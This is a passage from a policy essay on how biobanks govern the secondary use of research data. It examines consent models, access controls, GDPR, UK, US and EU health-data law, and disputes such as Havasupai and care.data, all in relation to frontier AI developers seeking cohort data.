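# What biobank secondary-use governance teaches about repurposing research datasets for frontier AI

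## Biobanks, secondary use and the move to commercial users

A biobank is an organised collection of biological samples and linked health data, kept for many future studies. Some hospitals run biobanks of tissue that pathologists no longer need for diagnosis. Other biobanks recruit from the general population. UK Biobank, a charity, enrolled 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 between 2006 and 2010 (Sudlow, Gallacher and colleagues, *UK Biobank*, 2015). It holds their blood, urine and saliva, their answers to long questionnaires, and links to their National Health Service records. In the United States, the All of Us programme of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had reached 747,000 people and 535,000 genomes by July 2026 (Stanciuc, *NIH unveils world's largest genomics-health database*, 2026).

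A custodian is the body that holds research data and decides who may use them. Secondary use is any use of the data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. Examples include a geneticist analysing hospital records and a company training software on research interviews.

### Why the samples come before the questions

Researchers can study the causes of a disease by asking people who already have it about their past. UK Biobank's *Protocol for a large-scale prospective epidemiological resource* (2007) gives the objections to relying on this design. Patients misremember, and the illness may already have changed their weight, diet or blood. Those with a fatal disease or dementia may have died or become unable to answer.

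The alternative is to measure many people while they are well and wait for some to fall ill. Sudlow and colleagues estimated that it takes 5,000 to 10,000 cases of a disease to reliably detect a factor that raises its odds by 30 to 50 per cent, and around 20,000 to detect factors that strengthen each other's effect. They expected about 800 UK Biobank participants to develop Alzheimer's disease by 2012, 9,000 by 2022 and 30,000 by 2027. Studies that have too few cases in the early years therefore become feasible later, using the same blood samples.

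A biobank's custodian cannot tell a volunteer which studies will use the sample. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (Neamțu, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a research biobank as serving third parties who will come at some undetermined future time, with "questions not yet formulated" and laboratory tests that do not yet exist. The controls that custodians have built all compensate in some way for what volunteers cannot be told.

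Samples and data need different handling because scarcity helps govern access only to samples. Blood runs out, so UK Biobank rations it and weighs each request against the likely benefit. Files do not run out, and the charity sets no limit on how many researchers may receive the same ones. In the first two years of access, about 85 per cent of applications asked for data only, according to Sudlow and colleagues. *Unlocking the potential of big data and AI in medicine* (2024) describes a wider shift in which biobanks that began as stores of samples have become mainly data infrastructures.

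### Consent to studies that do not exist yet

Under the traditional model of study-specific consent, researchers explain one study and the participant agrees to that study alone. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, explain why this model suits biobanks poorly. Contacting hundreds of thousands of people before every project is expensive, and people who receive repeated requests may start agreeing out of habit.

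Broad consent is agreement to a wide class of future research under stated oversight. *Context-Relative Norms Determine the Appropriate Type of Consent in Clinical Biobanks* uses that oversight to distinguish it from blanket consent, in which a person accepts all future uses and no ethics committee checks that they stay within the biobank's scope. UK Biobank's version of broad consent did not let volunteers permit some types of research and refuse others, as its *Information Leaflet* (2010) warned, so anyone who wanted that choice could not join.

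Tiered consent lets people accept or refuse separate kinds of use, such as commercial use. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* gives the example of a person who agrees to all future cancer research but nothing else. Dynamic consent uses an online platform where people receive news of studies and can revise their decisions over the years. Neamțu and colleagues find that dynamic consent improves engagement but remains largely at pilot scale and leaves out people with poor digital access.

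Under an opt-out arrangement, the custodian may use data or leftover samples unless the person objects. International ethics guidelines accept this for leftover clinical material only if people know about it, have adequate information and can refuse easily. The EU's European Health Data Space regulation, whose secondary-use rules start to apply in 2029, gives everyone in the Union a right to opt out of secondary use of their electronic health records.

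Some defenders of broad consent argue that the main danger to biobank participants is a leak of information, which depends far more on the custodian's security than on the topic of any study. On this view, volunteers lose little by not knowing the topics. Wiertz and Boldt reply that this argument reduces self-determination to avoiding harm, when people may also care which purposes they support. Their reply seems right, and it applies more strongly to commercial users, because a company with faultless security can still pursue an aim that a volunteer would have refused to support.

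### Controls after the signature

An access committee approves or refuses requests to use a custodian's data. UK Biobank's *Access Procedures* (2022) require every applicant, whether from a university or a company, to be a bona fide researcher proposing health-related research in the public interest. The procedures also require a definable scope and state that "an application to study anything about everything will not be successful."

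A material transfer agreement is the contract that binds a receiving institution to an approved use of samples or data. UK Biobank's (2021) agreement for data-only projects forbids the recipient to share, sell or give away the material. If the recipient breaches the agreement, UK Biobank may end it and demand that the recipient return or destroy the material it holds.

Purpose limitation is the rule that whoever collected data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. Legal tests determine what counts as incompatible. In a contract the rule is simpler, and the recipient may use the data only for the approved project.

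A secure research environment is a computing platform on which approved users analyse data that are meant to stay there. Staff or software inspect files before they leave, a step that custodians call an output check or airlock. Custodians can instead send each team a copy of the data. Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate in which a member recalled working with such a copy. His team developed AI algorithms to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, from the exercise tests of about 100,000 UK Biobank participants. The team kept the data on its own servers under a transfer agreement and deleted them after publishing in 2020.

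British custodians have since turned away from that model. HDR UK's *Trusted Research* dates the change to a 2020 green paper from an alliance of health-data holders, and UK Biobank moved to a cloud platform in 2024. Having researchers analyse data where it is held reduces copying but does not end it. In 2026, de-identified UK Biobank records that individuals had exported from the platform appeared in listings on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee report June 2026*.

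De-identified data have no names or other direct identifiers, but someone who links them to other records may still recognise a person. This risk is greatest with participant-level data, which have one row or file per person, and much smaller with totals and averages.

### The Five Safes

Custodians commonly check their arrangements against the five headings of the Five Safes framework, which are phrased as questions on its website. The right-hand column lists the control that usually addresses each question.

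| Heading | Question | Usual control |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use lawful, ethical and sensible? | Access committee, ethics review |
| Safe people | Can these users be trusted with the data? | Training, background checks, contract |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves identify someone? | De-identification |
| Safe settings | Does the facility prevent misuse and mistakes? | Secure research environment |
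| Safe outputs | Could the results identify someone? | Output check |

A range of British health research environments adopted the Five Safes in 2020, according to the UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. The Five Safes site says the headings must be judged together, because a custodian can allow richer data in a locked-down setting than it would release to the public. The site also separates projects, people and settings, which managers control, from data and outputs, which call for statistical judgement.

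Two of the questions fit AI awkwardly. "Safe projects" assumes that a committee can describe the use, and "safe outputs" assumes that the results are statistics. A trained model is an output, but nobody can read through it as they would a table of averages.

### Four kinds of commercial use

UK Biobank was open to companies from the start, but over 95 per cent of the researchers who registered in its first two years were academics. That period therefore provides little evidence of how well its rules work with commercial users. *How the world of biobanking is changing with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an objection in principle to commercial access, namely that welfare states gather health data on the basis of solidarity between citizens, and that the promise of private profit does not by itself justify a new use. The objection is much stronger against some companies than others.

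Of all commercial uses, volunteers were most likely to expect drug research. UK Biobank told them in its leaflet that approved users could include "commercial companies looking for new treatments". It later reported in a newsletter to participants that a bioinformatician at Kalbe Farma, Indonesia's largest pharmaceutical company, uses the data to study the genetics of obesity.

Insurers can use the same de-identified records to study which traits and habits are associated with illness, and the findings may eventually affect what they offer and at what price. The 2010 leaflet promised that insurers would not receive any individual's information, and for years UK Biobank treated the few insurance applicants like other researchers. In January 2025 its Access Committee decided to stop approving them, although nothing about the data had changed.

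A medical AI product is software that a company trains for a clinical task, such as detecting an irregular heartbeat, and then sells. A committee can identify the product's purpose and weigh its benefit. In the EU, the AI Act then adds a second layer of rules, because it exempts models built solely for scientific research but classes diagnostic tools as high-risk. Neamțu and colleagues point out that the Act's duties on representative data extend to the make-up of the biobank's cohort. For AI inside regulated medical products, those duties start in August 2028.

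Training a general-purpose model is a different request. The applicant is a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its model may later draft contracts, write code, tutor children and interpret scans. Health is one of thousands of uses, and the developer could not list them all.

Demand for biological data is growing. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, its sister company Isomorphic Labs, and Meta are putting $300 million into open data for AI models of biology. NIH (2026) is preparing existing biomedical resources for the same effort. In September 2026, Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million in OpenAI Foundation grants for life-science datasets, some of them epidemiological. These projects aim to provide open data for science, which is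 quite different from giving a cohort's records to a chatbot. The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data* describes a situation closer to that. It reports that Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from firms in biotech, finance and energy, and that many of those firms do not trust them with it.

### How a model differs from a copy of the data

When a custodian sends out a copy of a dataset, its source and owner are clear, and the recipient can delete it. Model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves, are harder to classify. They blend the influence of many sources, so no part of the file belongs to one cohort. Anyone who holds the file can copy it as easily as a spreadsheet and keep using it to answer questions that no access committee considered.

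Wiping the servers after publication, as the atrial fibrillation researchers did, deletes the records but leaves any algorithm trained on them intact. Withdrawal raises a similar problem. UK Biobank warned volunteers that it could not remove their data from analyses already done. That is a modest limit when the analysis is a published paper, but a much larger one when it is a model that people consult every day.

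Custodians have not settled whether a trained model counts as data or as a result. UK Biobank's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, treats the weights as the researcher's property and requires a copy back as part of the results. Researchers may share the trained model unless it could reproduce participant-level data, generate an equivalent, or otherwise substitute for access to the data. Sharing such a model counts as sharing the data, and the researcher has to judge whether this exception applies. The guidance also forbids researchers to put participant-level data into publicly available generative AI. UK LLC, which links long-running British population studies, is stricter. Its policy lets no AI model leave its secure environment (UK LLC, 2026), and an earlier version explained that weights may have participants' attributes embedded in them.

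### An invented cohort

A hypothetical university has followed 100,000 people for many years. It has recorded interviews with them, scanned them and linked their health records under broad consent for health research. The consent form does not mention AI. Each part of this example resembles something that real custodians hold.

A frontier developer asks for the data to make its general-purpose model better at medicine and at ordinary conversation about illness. The access committee has to decide whether that is health research. De-identification is difficult because interviewees name their relatives and towns, and a voice can identify the speaker. The developer will also want to train on its own machines, which would take the records out of the secure environment.

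Later the developer makes a seemingly smaller request. University researchers have trained a model on the cohort's data for an approved health project, and the developer asks for its weights. No participant's record would be transferred. Under rules like UK Biobank's, the researchers could agree without a new application, provided they judged that the data could not be recovered from the model.

The university needs to know which controls held when research data moved to companies, and why. A control held if the company did only what the custodian had approved. The reasons matter because some may not apply to AI developers. UK Biobank, for instance, warns researchers who neglect their obligations that they may find it harder to get further data. That warning matters much more to a laboratory planning ten more papers on the same cohort than to a developer that needs the data for a single training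 run.

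## How the law treats a new purpose for research data

The access committee's answer to the frontier developer would depend on where the university is. It depends mainly on the purpose of the new use in European law, and on whether anyone could recognise the people in the data in American law. Statutes set out what a custodian may do, but they don't show whether anyone obeys them. The Xianyu listings appeared despite UK Biobank's ban on selling its data.

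### The GDPR's presumption in favour of research

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been the EU's main privacy law since 2018. It covers personal data, meaning information about anyone the holder could identify. Records in which a code replaces the name usually remain personal data.

The purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It makes an exception for later scientific research, which the law presumes to be compatible with the original purposes if the researchers apply the safeguards in Article 89.

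The exception helps a hospital that wants to turn patient records into research data. It helps a biobank less, because a biobank's data are already research data and the exception applies only if the next use is also research. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, covers other uses in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), still a consultation draft. The draft requires the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) to run a compatibility test when data collected for research are used for another purpose.

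If the next use is research, the presumption also covers passing the data to another organisation. Neither the university nor the company has to run the test, even if the company aims to make a profit.

Besides compatibility, each controller needs a legal basis under Article 6, such as consent, a task in the public interest, or a legitimate interest that the individual's rights do not override. Health and genetic data need a further ground under Article 9, commonly explicit consent or a national research law, and member states may add their own conditions. The EDPB expects that controllers can often keep their original legal basis. It is more cautious where that basis was consent, because the new use may go beyond what the person agreed to.

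Article 89 requires measures that keep personal data to the minimum the research needs. If researchers can do the work with data that no longer identify anyone, they must use such data. The EDPB also suggests ethical oversight, secure processing environments and conditions on further use, all of which will be familiar to biobank managers. In one of its examples, an education agency gives approved researchers remote access to pupils' records and lets them download only aggregated data.

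Participants lose some control over their data when a use counts as research. The controller may keep the data for longer, may refuse to erase it if erasure would seriously impair the research, and may in some cases reject an objection. A developer whose training run qualified as research would gain these privileges.

### What the GDPR means by research

The GDPR's articles do not define scientific research. Recital 159 comes closest, calling for a broad reading that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves.

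The EDPB adds that the concept "may not be stretched beyond its common meaning", and its draft gives six factors for telling where that meaning stops:

- The work follows a systematic method, with a hypothesis or at least a stated objective.
- It keeps to the ethical standards of its field.
- Its results are verifiable and open to criticism, and the researchers share them, with allowance for trade secrets.
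- Qualified researchers choose the questions and methods without undue pressure.
- It aims to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest.
- It could contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in new ways.

The law presumes that work meeting all six is research. If some are missing, the controller has to justify the label.

In the EDPB's examples, a drug company's clinical trial counts as scientific research because independent researchers run it under a reviewed plan and publish the results. A retailer's analysis of its own customers does not, because marketing staff carry it out, nobody outside the company sees the results, and its only aim is commercial.

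The example closest to the developer's request is an invented generative AI start-up. It studies bias in AI models with a university faculty, submits to the university's ethics board, wins funding from a foundation that requires open results, and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The EDPB accepts this as research even though the start-up may also profit from the findings.

### The test for other purposes

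If the developer's use is not research, the university has to apply the test in Article 6(4) unless participants give new consent or a suitable EU or national law authorises the use. The test has five factors, and the results for the invented cohort would be roughly as follows.

1. The link between the old purpose and the new one. Better medical answers have some connection with health research. Drafting contracts and writing code have none.
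2. The context of collection, including the relationship between the people and the controller. These volunteers gave interviews to a university for health research, on a form that did not mention AI. Few would have expected a technology company to train a chatbot on them.
3. The nature of the data. Health records belong to the special categories that the GDPR protects most strictly.
4. The possible consequences for the people concerned. A model might reveal something about a participant, and the university could not retrieve the information from it.
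5. The safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation. The developer could offer good ones, but it also wants to train on its own machines, outside the university's secure environment.

The article does not rank the five factors. The controller makes the assessment, which a regulator can later challenge. The developer can easily improve only the safeguards. The other four factors depend on what the university collected and promised, and on what a general-purpose model is, so the request seems unlikely to pass.

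The compatibility test may not be available. PANELFIT, an EU-funded project that produced data protection guidance for researchers, holds that purposes beyond those a person consented to are incompatible, because consent is always specific and widening it afterwards is therefore unfair. On that reading, the developer would need new consent from 100,000 people.

However, a signed consent form does not always mean that consent is the legal basis for processing the data. Many universities ask for consent for ethical reasons but rely on their public-interest task as the basis under data protection law. The EDPB also distinguishes consent to take part in a study from consent under the GDPR. The law may therefore treat two cohorts with identical consent forms differently because their privacy notices state different legal bases.

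Recital 33 supports the broad consent that biobanks rely on by letting people consent to "certain areas of scientific research" under recognised ethical standards. The EDPB requires extra safeguards to make up for the missing detail about the research purpose. Several organisations may work under one such consent, so a company could use the cohort's data for health research that the consent covers.

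A general-purpose model is not an area of research in this sense. The EDPB's draft does not let a controller store data for "generic scientific research purposes" without a more specific aim, and building a model with thousands of uses is an even vaguer purpose.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a definition of scientific research to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, research may support innovation and serve a commercial interest. It must also contribute to knowledge or apply it in novel ways, aim to increase society's general knowledge and wellbeing, and follow the ethical standards of its field.

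The proposal is not yet law. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. Negotiations on a final text cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its position too, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) expects in February 2027.

Parliament has not settled the dispute over AI. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), written from the perspective of a group that represents researchers and libraries, reports that the two lead members have tabled opposing definitions of scientific research. Aura Salla's follows the template that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses for research and development. Marina Kaljurand's confines research to autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial interests. Some amendments would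 confirm that developing and training AI systems can be research if it meets the general conditions. Others, from parties on the far left and far right, would exclude such work.

The governments have moved towards the regulators' view. The Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026), written in April, proposed a definition that draws on the EDPB's factors, including independence and verifiable results. In its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in late November, Science Europe welcomed the progress but called for a definition based on method rather than on an expected contribution to innovation.

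The Omnibus could also give AI developers a route that does not depend on their work qualifying as research. The Commission proposed an article confirming that AI development can rest on legitimate interest. The Council's presidency dropped it in April. The Council of the EU note explained that regulators had already accepted the point, that the GDPR should stay neutral between technologies, and that an unconditional right to object might be hard to honour in AI systems. The article was back by October.

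In noyb's *AI* (2026), the privacy group's founder, Max Schrems, calls the new version a "digital expropriation of Europeans" that would let companies use decades of accumulated data. Rudl points out that the right to object remains, though he too considers the legal grounds weak.

The article would probably change less for biobanks than noyb fears. Legitimate interest is a basis under Article 6, but health data also need a ground under Article 9. A June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) adds an Article 9 exception for AI, but only for sensitive data that remain in a training set by accident after the developer has tried to keep them out. The exception does not apply where the sensitive data are necessary for the purpose, as they are when a developer asks for a cohort's health records to improve its model's medical ability. If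 the final law keeps that wording, the developer will still need explicit consent or another existing ground.

Under the same draft, de-identified data that are not personal in a custodian's hands may become personal when they reach an organisation with the means to identify people, and this affects the custodian as well as the recipient. A company that holds much of the public web has more means to identify people than most university departments do.

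### Britain's wider definition

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and amended its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act's main data protection provisions, including those on research, came into force on 5 February 2026.

The Act defines scientific research in statute, while the EU is still negotiating its definition. The Act's definition covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. Technological development qualifies on the same condition. A public health study counts only if it is conducted in the public interest. The Act has no general requirement of independence, published results or benefit to society, so it leaves the regulator and the courts to decide much of what qualifies. Its operative text also provides for consent to an area of research, which EU law mentions only in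 a recital.

Article 5(1)(b) in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) now compares later uses of data with "the purposes for which the controller collected the data", and collection includes obtaining data from someone other than the person the data describe. A developer that receives a cohort's records has therefore collected them for its own purposes, and the rule compares its later uses with those. The terms the volunteers signed limit the university when it decides whether to hand over the records. After that, limits on the developer have to come mainly from the transfer agreement.

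A new Article 8A in British law lists the purposes that count as compatible with the original one, including research with safeguards. The law defines research broadly, but if the controller originally relied on consent, the research entry does not apply and the controller generally has to ask for consent again. Universities that rely on their public task instead of consent do not face this restriction. They may also be excused from telling participants about a new research use if that would take disproportionate effort, as it easily might in a cohort that began decades ago.

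Linked health-service records are also subject to the common-law duty of confidence, which protects identifiable patient information. Arguing that the new use is research does not remove that duty.

### The United States: a question of identifiability

The main American protection for research participants is the Common Rule, a regulation shared by about twenty federal agencies. It covers research those agencies conduct or fund and has no general principle of purpose limitation.

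The rule protects "human subjects", meaning living people with whom a researcher interacts or about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information. Information is identifiable if the researcher can readily ascertain whose it is. Once the university has removed the identifiers, an outside scientist who studies the file is not doing human subjects research, so no ethics board has to review the project and nobody has to seek new consent, whatever the scientist's purpose. In 2015 the agencies proposed to cover all biological specimens, identifiable or not, but they dropped the idea from the final version, which they published in 2017.

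For the invented cohort, the names and voices in the interviews make identifiability an obstacle. The definition also depends on who the investigator is, so a developer with vast stores of text and audio might be able to trace a file to someone when a small laboratory could not. If the linked records came from hospitals, HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies to their release. Its standard method of de-identification removes relatives' names, most place names smaller than a state, and voice prints, which would leave little of an interview that is useful for training a conversational model.

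The consent form can impose a limit that the definition does not. Since the revision, a form for a study that collects identifiable information must state either that researchers may strip the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again, or that they will not. A university that promised not to do this has given up the easiest route to reuse. Funders may also be stricter. NIH, for example, restricts the sharing of generative AI models trained on its controlled-access genomic data.

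The revised rule also created broad consent, an option for institutions that want to store and reuse identifiable data. The institution must describe the kinds of research in enough detail that a reasonable person would expect them, disclose whether it may share the data and with what types of researchers, and warn participants that they may never hear about particular studies. An ethics board then checks that each new use falls within the consent. If someone refuses, the board may not later waive consent for storing or reusing that person's identifiable data.

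Broad consent is most useful when research needs to know who people are, for instance to link their records over a lifetime. Perversely, an institution that relies on it must track every refusal, while a competitor that strips names can skip the procedure and give the data to anyone. The cohort's consent to "health research" would not cover training a general-purpose model, because a reasonable person would not expect that use.

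### The European Health Data Space

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) creates the European Health Data Space, the only one of these four regimes designed for secondary use of health data. EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025) lists staged application dates in March of 2027, 2029, 2031 and 2035. Most secondary-use rules, including those for biobank data, apply from 2029. The rules for genomic data and for data from research cohorts and health surveys apply from 2031.

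Under the regulation, a company applies to a national health data access body, and if that body issues a permit, the university must supply the data. The university's own access committee would lose the power to refuse, although member states may set stricter rules for genetic and biobank data.

Permits are available only for listed purposes. Summaries such as A&O Shearman's *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems* include training and testing algorithms and AI systems in the list, but the regulation treats the training of algorithms as one form of scientific research related to health or care. That research must contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, medicines or devices, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. A company building software to read heart traces would easily meet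 these conditions. A frontier developer could describe the medical part of its model in these terms, but the access body would have to decide how to treat everything else the model does.

The law forbids using the data to make harmful decisions about people based on their health data, to exclude them from insurance or credit, or to change their premiums. It also bans using the data for advertising, marketing, or developing harmful products such as tobacco. The advertising ban could be a problem for a developer whose chatbot carries adverts, even if the developer asked for the data to improve medical answers.

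Approved users work inside a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data. They must not try to identify anyone and must publish their results within 18 months of finishing. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once. Developers could not copy a dataset to their own machines and would have to train inside the environment, which is hard to imagine for a frontier-scale model. Adapting an existing model on a small amount of health data is more plausible. The developer could then download the weights only if they contained no personal data, which European regulators judge case by case.

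People can opt out at any time without giving a reason. An opt-out blocks later permits but not earlier ones, so it would not affect a model a company had already trained.

An access body can revoke a permit and exclude a user for up to five years. Fines for forbidden uses, for taking personal data out of the environment or for re-identifying people can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A frontier developer with no plans to return might ignore an exclusion, but not a fine that grows with its revenue. Access bodies have yet to issue a permit under these rules, so it is unknown how often they will impose such fines.

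### Is training a general-purpose model research?

In Europe and Britain, much depends on whether a training run counts as scientific research, and there is a reasonable case that it does. Recital 159 expressly includes technological development and privately funded research. Frontier developers employ qualified scientists who test hypotheses and run controlled experiments. The EDPB accepted a generative AI company's project as research. Wyber reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argues that research should be defined "by its purpose, methodology and contribution to knowledge", whoever carries it out. Wyber adds that the Commission is courting AI researchers as a strategic asset, which would be hard to reconcile with a law that did not treat their core work as research.

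The case against starts with the example the EDPB approved, in which a start-up studied bias under outside ethical review, published its findings, and did not use the data to build its product. A commercial training run has a release date and a revenue target, and the developer keeps much of what it learns inside the company. Years earlier, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2020), who oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, had wanted to separate research that benefits society from research that primarily serves private interests, and had described corporate secrecy in the technology sector as a major barrier to social science.

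A developer could point out that a drug trial also has deadlines and ends in a product, and that the EDPB readily accepts trials, but the two use data differently. In a trial, participants' data answer a question about their disease, and others can check the answer. In a general-purpose training run, the cohort's records are material for a product. The developer may learn a good deal about training methods, just as the retailer in the EDPB's example learned something from its customers' data, but the volunteers' records are rarely the evidence for what the developer learns.

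Under the EDPB's draft factors, some of a company's projects could count as research while others did not. A published study, with ethical review, of whether cohort data improve a model's diagnoses would probably be research, but training the next commercial release probably would not. Releasing the studied model commercially would be a new purpose, so the developer would first have to run the compatibility test if the weights still contained personal data.

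The British definition strengthens the developer's case because a court would have to decide only whether the work can reasonably be described as scientific, and plenty of machine-learning work can. The developer would still have to show that the particular training run was research rather than product development, which is harder if the model was trained for sale.

### The invented cohort under each regime

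The table gives the likely answers to the developer's two requests under each regime, assuming that regime applies to the university. In every case, the cohort has only broad consent to health research.

| Regime | Records, to train a general-purpose model | Weights of the university's health model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Probably no. Not research on the EDPB's draft factors, and a poor fit with the compatibility test. New explicit consent would be the safest route. | Depends on whether the weights contain personal data. |
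| UK law | Arguable if the university relied on its public task. Needs new consent if it relied on consent. | Same question as under the GDPR. |
| Common Rule | Yes without new consent if truly de-identified, which is difficult for interviews and voices. | Outside the rule unless the developer could readily identify people from them. |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 or 2031 | Only for a health research purpose, under a permit and inside a secure environment. | If trained under a permit, they may leave only as non-personal data. |

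The regimes differ in how they treat research records, but their rules for the weights of a trained model are almost the same. Under all of them, the main legal question is whether someone could recover information about a person from the weights. If nobody could, data protection law and the Common Rule no longer apply to the model, and the developer may use it for contracts, code or anything else. The volunteers' agreement to health research would limit the model's use only if the university had written that limit into a contract.

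## Disputes in which research material went beyond what people had agreed to

Custodians have often left out limits on reuse, or worded them so loosely that participants and researchers understood them differently. Since the late 1990s, some of these misunderstandings have reached courts, regulators and official inquiries. The records of these cases give unusually detailed accounts of how the limits failed, because institutions had to hand over documents they would not otherwise have published.

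The same records cannot show how often controls fail, because people don't sue over projects that keep to their consent forms or over misuses they never hear about. The Havasupai Tribe in Arizona learned what researchers had done with its members' blood only because a member attended a student's presentation. Many disputes also end in a settlement, which leaves the legal question open.

### Agreement that nobody gave

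In December 1998 Iceland's parliament passed a law to create a Health Sector Database, which would hold information from the whole population's medical records. In January 2000 the government licensed a subsidiary of deCODE Genetics, a Reykjavik biotechnology company, to build and run it. According to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, deCODE received exclusive access to the medical records, family trees and genetic information of 270,000 people. A pressure group, Mannvernd, formed to oppose the database.

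Nobody asked patients for consent. Patients who did not want their records included had to notify the Medical Director of Health. The Act repeatedly described the data as non-identifiable.

In February 2000, the guardian of Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir, then a teenager, asked that her dead father's records be kept out of the database. The Medical Director refused a year later because the law gave relatives no such right. The district court dismissed her case for lack of legal standing (Gertz, 2004, *An analysis of the Icelandic Supreme Court judgement*), but she won on appeal in November 2003.

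In *Ragnhildur Guðmundsdóttir vs. The State of Iceland* (2003), the Icelandic Supreme Court held that Ragnhildur could not exercise her father's rights for him, but that she had an interest of her own because his records might reveal hereditary traits she shared.

The judges accepted that the planned encryption was virtually impossible to break. But it seemed to cover only identity numbers, with names and exact addresses omitted from the database. A person's age, home district, marital status, education, occupation and diagnosis could all remain, and the court thought these might be enough to identify someone. The Act also did not define what queries the company could run on the database or what form the results would take.

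The government had arranged supervision by the data protection authority, an operating committee and an ethics committee, but the court held that this could not replace definite rules in the statute. Without such rules, the supervisors had no fixed standard to apply, and officials could change the licence conditions within very vague limits. This reasoning is relevant to any AI developer whose main safeguard is a review board, although the judgment concerned a constitutional duty of the Icelandic state and does not bind private contracts.

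The court said that giving a private company access to records without explicit consent did not necessarily breach the constitution. deCODE had not begun to compile the database when the court ruled, and the court already doubted that anyone would. The company never built it, and continued its research with volunteers who had consented. In 2013 the data protection authority rejected deCODE's plan to infer the genetic make-up of some 280,000 people from relatives who had taken part, without asking those people first.

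England's care.data programme relied on the same presumption. According to the charity brainstrust, the plan was to copy anonymised records from general practitioners (GPs) to a central database at the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC), to show how care varied and where it needed investment. In early 2014 NHS England sent households a leaflet about the scheme and their right to opt out, but many people did not notice the leaflet. GPs and privacy campaigners objected. Newspapers then reported that a predecessor of the HSCIC had released hospital records to an actuaries' society for work on insurance. NHS England postponed the launch, and the GP records were never copied to the central database.

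The opt-out also failed. About 700,000 patients told the HSCIC not to pass on their data, but it disregarded their choice until April 2016, according to The Conversation. An opt-out protects people only if the custodian can find their records and act on the request, and the HSCIC failed to do so with data it already held.

NHS England closed care.data in July 2016, on the day Dame Fiona Caldicott published the National Data Guardian's *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016), according to Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016). The UK government's *Review of health and care data security and consent* attributed the closure to her proposed opt-out going further than the one planned for care.data. The Care Act 2014 had already limited the Health and Social Care Information Centre (HSCIC) to releasing data for health and care purposes, and in 2018 the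 NHS introduced a national opt-out from research and planning uses.

### Use beyond the stated study

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live in and around the Grand Canyon and have very high rates of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from more than 200 of them. Members understood that the project would look for causes of diabetes, but the consent form allowed research on "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders."

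The researchers found little about diabetes. They and others later used the samples in work on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, heard a doctoral student at the university present some of this work and asked whether he had permission. The inbreeding research offended many members, and the migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon.

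The tribe and individual members sued. A trial court dismissed their claims on procedural grounds, but the Arizona Court of Appeals revived them in 2008. The university settled in 2010, paying $700,000 to 41 people, returning the remaining blood and promising other help to the tribe. The lead geneticist maintained that the consent form covered her work, and no court decided whether it did.

Judged by the written form alone, she had a reasonable case. But people had agreed to what they were told in conversation, which was about diabetes, and some of them were not fluent in English. The form recorded a broader permission, and an institution that later relies on its signed forms can easily miss the difference. The university in the invented cohort would have the same problem if its interviewers had talked about heart disease while the form covered health research.

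De-identification would not have prevented the Havasupai dispute. The migration studies upset the Havasupai because of what they implied about the whole tribe, regardless of who gave each sample. The case set no precedent, though many ethics boards now use it in training. The revised Common Rule later made explicit that tribal laws giving research participants extra protection still apply.

Texas hospitals prick the heels of newborn babies and send dried blood spots to the state to screen for rare diseases. In 2002 the state health department began keeping the leftover spots indefinitely and supplying some for research. Parents knew about the screening, at least in principle, but the department did not ask them about storage or research.

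Five parents sued in 2009. That year the legislature told the department to inform parents and let them object, and in December the department settled by agreeing to destroy more than five million stored spots. Two months later the *Texas Tribune* revealed that the department had also given about 800 spots to a military laboratory building a forensic DNA database. Many parents who would have accepted medical research might well have refused this use.

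A 2011 state law then required the department to destroy newborn blood spots within two years unless a parent agreed to longer storage. In 2014, Congress required consent for federally funded research on such spots. That requirement lapsed when the revised Common Rule took effect, so researchers can again use de-identified spots without consent where state law allows it.

Because Texas had not asked parents for permission, the settlement led to researchers losing an archive that covered almost every child born in the state over several years, including children whose parents would gladly have said yes. Texas could at least destroy the spots, because they were physical objects in its own storage.

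### Transfer to a company

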